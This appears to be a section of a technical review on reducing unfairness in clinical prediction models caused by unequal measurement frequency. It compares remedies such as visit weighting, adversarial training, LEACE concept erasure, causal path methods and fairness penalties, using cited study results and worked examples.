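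The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. It lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions. High-risk systems include emergency triage tools and many medical devices that use AI. The Act originally applied these duties to triage tools from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed postponing both dates in November 2025, so the text and timetable may have changed. The Act's data requirements do not mention measurement frequency, so an audit could formally meet them without including any of the first three steps.

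## What reduces the unfairness, and what does it cost?

Developers can remove the measurement pattern from a model, correct for it during training, or ask hospitals to change how staff measure patients. Researchers disagree about whether to remove the pattern. The remedies they have tested mostly target race, sex or age rather than measurement frequency, and nearly all either reduce accuracy or leave part of the problem in place.

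### Should a model use the measurement pattern?

Sisk and colleagues recommend that models use information about which measurements were taken and how often, and they reviewed 36 papers with methods for doing so. In 24 of them, the model's inputs included missingness indicators or a summary such as the number of measurements. These inputs take little computation and work with any type of model. Two comparisons of methods for repeated measurements also found that much more complex models predicted little better than simple summaries did.

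But Sisk and colleagues accept that the link between measurement and outcome may not hold elsewhere, and that introducing the model can change what staff measure. This creates a risk of feedback. If a high score prompts a nurse to check a patient every hour instead of every four hours, the extra readings may raise the score again. Sisk and colleagues therefore want developers to revalidate these models regularly, and perhaps to model the effect of earlier predictions.

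One reason to remove the testing pattern from a model is that predictions based on it can fail when doctors change their habits. In Groenwold's simulation, such predictions had large errors once doctors tested everyone. Unequal testing is another reason, because a model that scores undertested patients too low may lead staff to monitor them even less. The drawback is that removal also discards real information, which improved predictions in the simulation for as long as doctors kept their habits.

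Removing the ordering pattern should reduce accuracy only slightly once a model has test results, since adding the pattern to those results barely improved predictions in the MIMIC-IV preprint. The loss would probably be larger early in a stay, before results arrive. But dropping explicit counts and indicators may not remove the pattern, which a model can often infer from its other inputs.

Developers can train the model with and without the workflow signal and compare errors by group. Keeping the signal is easiest to defend if the model stays at the hospital where it was developed and the comparison shows that keeping it leaves no group worse off. Removing the signal is the safer default for an embedding that other hospitals will reuse, because its developers cannot know what a test order will mean at those hospitals.

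### Weighting visits by how likely they were

Inverse intensity weighting keeps all the data but counts some visits more than others. The analyst estimates how likely a visit was at each time, given the patient's history, and weights each visit by

weight = 1 ÷ estimated chance of the visit.

Suppose a child is ill in 4 weeks out of 12. The clinic sees the child in all 4 of those weeks but in only 2 of the 8 healthy ones, so the child is ill at 67% of visits. Visits in ill weeks were certain and get a weight of 1, while visits in healthy weeks had a 25% chance and get a weight of 4. The weighted share of illness is 4 ÷ (4 + 2 × 4), or 33%, which matches the true share of 4 weeks in 12.

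Vader's *Informed presence in electronic health record data* applied this method to children with organ transplants. It estimated how steroid treatment affects the rate of cytomegalovirus infection in the blood, which can be dangerous after a transplant. Because both treatment and illness can bring a child to the clinic, an analysis that uses only data from visits can find a link between the two even if neither causes the other.

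In an ordinary analysis, the infection rate was 1.91 times as high with steroids (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.47). Weighting reduced the ratio to 1.49 (0.80 to 2.78), removing nearly half of the apparent excess, and the remainder could be due to chance. The drop shows that the visit pattern affects the estimate, but it doesn't show that the weighted figure is right, because the true ratio is unknown. Weighting also made the estimate slightly less precise.

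The weighting method needs a record that contains whatever drives the visits, and it cannot supply data on patients who never came. Vader's study estimated the effect of a treatment and did not measure the accuracy or fairness of a prediction. Used in training an embedding, these weights could keep heavily monitored patients from dominating, but they would not stop the embedding from encoding how often a patient came.

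### Splitting the embedding in two

Liao and colleagues, whose probes recovered sex, age and race from intensive care data, also built a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them. Its embedding is split into a part, b, meant to hold the sensitive attribute and a part, z, meant to hold everything else. Developers would discard b and make predictions from z.

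Training maximises a sum of four terms:

(β/T) × reconstruction + α × (how well b predicts the attribute) − γ × (dependence between b and z) − θ × (error in predicting organ failure).

T is the length of the record, and the researchers choose the four weights. The reconstruction term also includes the usual penalty for embeddings that stray from a standard distribution. A larger θ generally improves predictions of the SOFA organ failure score and makes b less predictive of the attribute.

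| Attribute | AUROC from the full time series | AUROC from b | SOFA error from z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.857 | 0.817 | 1.75 |
| Age | 0.876 | 0.841 | 1.73 |
| Race | 0.833 | 0.755 | 1.76 |

An ordinary model had a SOFA error of 1.69 points, so handling one attribute raised the error by only 2.4% to 4.1%. Handling all three at once raised it more, to 1.90 points, and to 2.91 when the researchers gave the most weight to predicting the attributes.

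These results show that b contains the attribute, but they do not rule out that z contains it too. For race, b predicts less well than the full time series does, and the missing information may have been lost or may still be in z. The penalty on dependence between b and z should make the second less likely, but checking this requires training a new probe on z, which the main results do not include. Liao and colleagues therefore report a trade-off between predicting organ failure and collecting the attribute in b, which is not quite the same as keeping it out of z.

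### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses two networks. The first predicts the outcome, and the second, the adversary, predicts the patient's group from the first network's output. Training rewards the first network for accurate predictions and penalizes it when the adversary predicts the group correctly.

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, used this method to screen emergency patients for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. If P is the predictor's error and A the adversary's, the predictor minimises

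P + P/A − αA,

where α sets the importance of fairness. The middle term is large at the start if the adversary succeeds easily, so it pushes the predictor to make the adversary's task harder. The adversary also receives the true diagnosis. This directs training toward *equalised odds*, which means equal true-positive and false-positive rates in every group.

The first experiment targeted ethnicity. The team trained the model on Oxford patients and tested it on 72,223 admissions at four English hospital groups, including later patients in Oxford. In Oxford, the standard deviation of the true-positive rate across ethnic groups fell from 3.9 to 2.2 percentage points. At each of the other three hospital groups, it fell by 0.1 points, which is too little to matter. The AUROC changed by at most 0.010.

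The second experiment pooled the four hospital groups and used adversarial training to reduce differences between them. The spread in true-positive rates fell from 2.0 to 1.7 points and the spread in false-positive rates from 5.3 to 4.8, while the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.905 to 0.902. Adversarial training had little benefit outside Oxford.

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of untested patients by taking their negative training cases from before the pandemic, when patients could not have had COVID-19. They handled the inputs less carefully, replacing missing values with the median, though they acknowledge that the gaps may have carried useful information or reflected differences in practice.

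The adversary receives only the final score and the diagnosis, so the method limits only what can be inferred about ethnicity from the score. The predictor's hidden layers may still encode ethnicity, and the protection would not apply if another team reused them as an embedding.

### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Concept erasure changes the embedding itself after training. The most widely known linear method is LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived from a simple fact. No linear classifier can predict a group better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average embedding. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

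new x = x − W⁺PW(x − mean of x).

W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, P picks out the direction associated with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts what P picked out.

Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, a severity score and a count of tests. Groups A and B are the same size, and staff give patients in group A four more tests than equally ill patients in group B. The table shows what LEACE does when half of each group is severely ill, and when three-quarters of group A and one-quarter of group B are.

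| Patient | Severity and tests before | After, groups equally ill | After, group A sicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mild | 1 and 5 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 and 2 |
| A, severe | 3 and 9 | 3 and 7 | 2.5 and 6 |
| B, mild | 1 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 1.5 and 4 |
| B, severe | 3 and 5 | 3 and 7 | 3.5 and 8 |

If the groups are equally ill, LEACE gives the ideal result. It subtracts two from the test count of every patient in group A and adds two to the count of every patient in group B. Severity stays the same, and sicker patients still have higher test counts.

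If group A is sicker, severity is also associated with the group, so LEACE shifts the severity scores too. The group averages then match, but a severely ill patient scores 2.5 in group A and 3.5 in group B. A model that flags scores of 3 or more would have found every severely ill patient before the erasure, but afterwards it misses all of those in group A. A probe that compares only equally ill patients can still tell the groups apart perfectly.

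*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. When a diagnosis and an attribute are associated, an embedding can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis only by losing all its linear information about the diagnosis. A probe score of 0.5 after LEACE is therefore weak reassurance, especially on the data used to fit LEACE, where an optimal linear probe scores 0.5 by construction.

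In their medical test, He and colleagues used chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and a chest tube as the attribute to hide. A chest tube is a trace of treatment, so it is closer to a measurement pattern than race is. After applying LEACE, they could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their own version removes only the differences between groups within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, with about the same leakage. However, developers must fit it to one diagnosis, using labels for both the diagnosis and the attribute, so a foundation model with many uses would need many versions of its embedding.

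### What erasure did for missed disease

Askari and Golnari provide the clearest evidence that erasure can reduce unfair errors. In a November 2026 study, they used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from embeddings of chest X-rays, then trained small neural networks on the embeddings to detect disease. They measured how often the networks classified ill patients as healthy, and compared each age group's rate with that of the largest group.

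For patients under 40, the gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP embeddings, and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with RAD-DINO embeddings. It also narrowed for patients aged 40 to 60. AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

Not every group benefited. With BiomedCLIP, the rate of missed cases among patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the reference group's to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a gap of zero. With RAD-DINO, the gap hardly changed.

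Nonlinear probes recovered much of the information that LEACE was meant to erase. With RAD-DINO, they still identified sex with an AUROC of 0.994, down from 0.998 before erasure. The AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.692 for age and from 0.804 to 0.666 for race. Less information survived in BiomedCLIP, where the AUROC for sex was 0.794, and the age gaps also shrank more. This is consistent with the remaining information sustaining the gaps, but two models are too few to establish that.

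This study used images. In structured records, the measurement pattern poses a further difficulty. If developers used LEACE to erase the test count instead of race, they would also lose some information about severity, as in the example where group A was sicker.

### Which routes from group to prediction are acceptable?

A patient's group can influence a prediction by several routes, and some may be legitimate. Path-specific causal fairness measures the routes separately so that developers can decide which to block. Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, divide the variables into the patient's group, the outcome, the clinical record, and background factors. They then estimate three effects:

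- The **direct effect** is the change in the outcome or prediction if the patient's group changed but the record stayed the same.
- The **indirect effect** is the change if the group stayed the same but the record became what it would have been for the other group.
- The **spurious effect** comes from background factors that are associated with the group without being caused by it.

The measurement pattern does not fit neatly into this scheme. Visit frequency counts as a background factor, along with other demographic traits and earlier illnesses. But the embedding, which belongs to the clinical record, can also encode how often the patient visited. In the study's schizophrenia model, the record consists largely of frequencies, including how often laboratory tests were done.

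The classification determines which remedy applies. If patients visit less because clinicians treat their group worse, group membership affects visit frequency, so the effect of the missing visits is indirect. An analysis that treats visit frequency as a background variable labels the same effect spurious. Kashyap and colleagues justify their choice by noting that visit frequency can stand in for unrecorded social conditions and trust in health care. That is reasonable, but visit frequency can also reflect how clinicians treat the group.

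The researchers tested the approach on four diseases. For heart attack, lupus and diabetes, a simple model made predictions from 768-number embeddings of Columbia University records. The schizophrenia model used Medicaid claims and no foundation model. They compared men with women for heart attack and lupus, and Black with White patients for diabetes and schizophrenia.

| Disease | Highest AUROC | AUROC after the remedy | Result of the remedy |
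|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.814 | 0.695 | Direct effect gone, indirect effect down from 0.153 to 0.027 |
| Lupus | 0.726 | 0.680 | Direct effect gone |
| Diabetes | 0.743 | 0.689 | Direct and indirect effects gone |
| Schizophrenia | 0.759 | 0.758 | Direct effect gone, spurious effect nearly unchanged |
| Schizophrenia | 0.759 | 0.698 | Direct effect gone, spurious effect down from −0.069 to −0.042 |

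The two schizophrenia rows are the most relevant to measurement frequency. Removing the direct effect of race barely lowered the AUROC, but reducing the spurious effect by about 40% lowered it by 0.061. The spurious effect includes ten measures of visit frequency.

No method was best for every disease. The crude approach of dropping the features that differed most between groups sometimes worked better than methods designed for causal fairness. Leaving out race and gender was not a reliable solution. For lupus, it gave the best AUROC, but the estimated direct effect of gender grew from −0.038 to −0.089. The model could not use gender directly without having it as an input, so the estimate probably reflects information about gender in parts of the embedding that the researchers left out of the effect calculation.

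The direct effect was 0.003 in the heart attack data and 0.073 in the model's predictions. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the model introduced a bias that the data did not contain. But part of the increase may come from converting the predictions into yes/no flags, which usually outnumber the cases of a rare disease. If a disease affects 3% of men and 2% of women, and the model flags 30% of men and 20% of women, the difference grows from 1 percentage point to 10, although the ratio is the same.

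### Synthetic counterparts

*FairEHR-CLP* (Wang, Pillai and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to give similar embeddings to patients with similar health but different demographics. For each patient, it creates a synthetic counterpart with a new sex, race, ethnicity, age and insurance type. One model generates matching vital signs and laboratory results, and a language model paraphrases the notes. Training then moves each patient's embedding closer to the counterpart's and further from other patients' embeddings.

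The team predicted delirium, opioid use disorder and readmission in surgical patients aged 50 or older, using data from Stanford, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The table averages the published results over the nine combinations of outcome and dataset. The gap is the average difference between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Method | AUROC | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out demographics | 0.837 | 3.2 |
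| Adversarial training | 0.827 | 4.6 |
| FairEHR-CLP | 0.885 | 3.7 |
| Notes-based model with no fairness method | 0.873 | 5.1 |

FairEHR-CLP was the most accurate method in this table, but leaving out demographics gave a smaller gap in all nine comparisons, though most of the individual differences are within the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues call the two methods comparable in fairness, which is reasonable, but the results don't show that the counterparts improved on omitting demographics. Adversarial training did worse than omission on both measures, so its small loss of performance in the COVID-19 study does not carry over to every task.

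Wang and colleagues also propose a fairness index, but the printed formula averages each group's signed deviation from the overall error rate, so deviations above and below that rate can cancel out. Two groups with error rates of 10% and 30% would get a perfect score of zero if the overall rate were 20%.

The counterparts also do little to correct unequal measurement. The software generates a counterpart's vital signs and test results from the real patient's, after chained equations have filled in the missing values. If staff tested the patient too little because of race, the counterpart has a different race but its data probably still reflect the undertesting. A better counterpart would show what the record would have contained if staff had tested the patient as they test the other group, but nobody has those results.

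### Adding a fairness penalty

A more direct approach is to add the gap between groups to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups.

*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah) tested such penalties at many values of λ for three definitions of fairness: equal distributions of scores, equalised odds, and similar scores among patients who have the outcome. The data covered about 199,000 patients at Stanford, 8.1 million in an insurance database and 26,170 in MIMIC-III, and the outcomes included death in hospital, long stays and readmission.

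The penalties worsened the models' performance and created differences in calibration between groups. For example, suppose 10% of group A and 20% of group B deteriorate, and a model predicts exactly these risks. A strong penalty on unequal average scores pushes both predictions to 15%. The model then overestimates risk in group A and underestimates it in group B, the sicker group. Pfohl and colleagues found that these relative errors could arise whether or not calibration within the groups changed much.

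They also warn that such penalties cannot correct errors in how the data measure health. A penalty on missed cases counts only the cases in the labels, so it does not protect ill patients whom nobody tested. When Kashyap and colleagues added a penalty for unequal odds to their own models, they could not keep reasonable accuracy.

### Changing the measurements

Hospitals can also address the cause by measuring equally ill patients equally often. Every study of a remedy described above changed the model, its training or the analysis rather than the care, so what follows is an inference from how measurement affects predictions.

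One way to do this is to test patients on a standard schedule, like the routine glucose testing in the neurological intensive care unit that Albers and colleagues studied. Measurement frequency would then reveal little about severity or group. Staff could still add tests when they are worried about a patient, so the schedule would only set a minimum, and patients' records could still differ.

The drawbacks are considerable. Extra blood draws wake patients, add to blood loss and produce false alarms, and some hospitals are cutting routine tests. If one group gets unnecessary tests, raising everyone to its rate would give other patients unnecessary tests too. Different schedules at different hospitals would also make it easier to identify the hospital from a patient's record. A new schedule changes what a missing test means, so developers would have to retrain or recalibrate existing models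 before the hospital could rely on them again.

A more targeted approach is to test patients whom staff would otherwise leave untested. Suppose a group includes 800 such patients, 40 of whom are ill. Testing all 800 would find the 40 cases. Testing a random 200 would find about 10, which the hospital would multiply by four to estimate that 40 cases are missing. With a sample this small, the estimate would usually fall between about 20 and 60 by chance.

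Even a rough figure like this adds information that reweighting and provisional labels cannot, because it covers patients whom doctors had no reason to test. The sample has to be random, or doctors' suspicions would shape the new data too. Hospitals would also need to use only low-risk tests and explain to patients why they are offering them.

People who never reach the hospital need better access to care, which neither change provides.

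### The remedies compared

The remedies correct different faults, so an audit should come before choosing one. For example, erasing race from an embedding will not fix a biased label, and better labels will not make a model work at a hospital with different routines. The table includes three remedies from earlier sections: provisional labels for untested patients, the choice of imputation method, and separate thresholds for patients with different amounts of testing.

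| Remedy | Best evidence of benefit | Cost or main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop counts and missingness indicators | None on group gaps; little accuracy at stake in the MIMIC-IV preprint | The pattern can survive in other inputs |
| Weight visits | Rate ratio fell from 1.91 to 1.49 | Less precision; no test on predictions |
| Split the embedding | One part collected most of the information on sex, age or race | SOFA error up 2.4% to 4.1% for one attribute; the other part may still reveal it |
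| Adversarial training | Smaller ethnic differences in Oxford | Almost no gain in true-positive rates elsewhere; worse than omitting demographics in a second study |
| LEACE | Age gap in missed disease down by up to 11 points | AUROC down 0.01 to 0.02; nonlinear traces remain; tested on images |
| Path-specific methods | Direct effects removed for four diseases | AUROC loss from almost nothing to 0.12; depends on the causal diagram |
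| Synthetic counterparts | Higher accuracy than other fairness methods | Larger gaps than omitting demographics |
| Fairness penalties | They can narrow the chosen gap | Worse performance and unequal calibration |
| Provisional labels | Smaller gaps in simulations | Can fail if doctors know more than the record contains |
| Choice of imputation | Large changes in who gets priority | No method is consistently fairest |
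| Separate thresholds | Coverage near 90% at every level of testing | Does not improve the ranking of patients |
| Standard schedules and extra testing | Inferred, not tested | Money, discomfort and false alarms; existing models need retraining |
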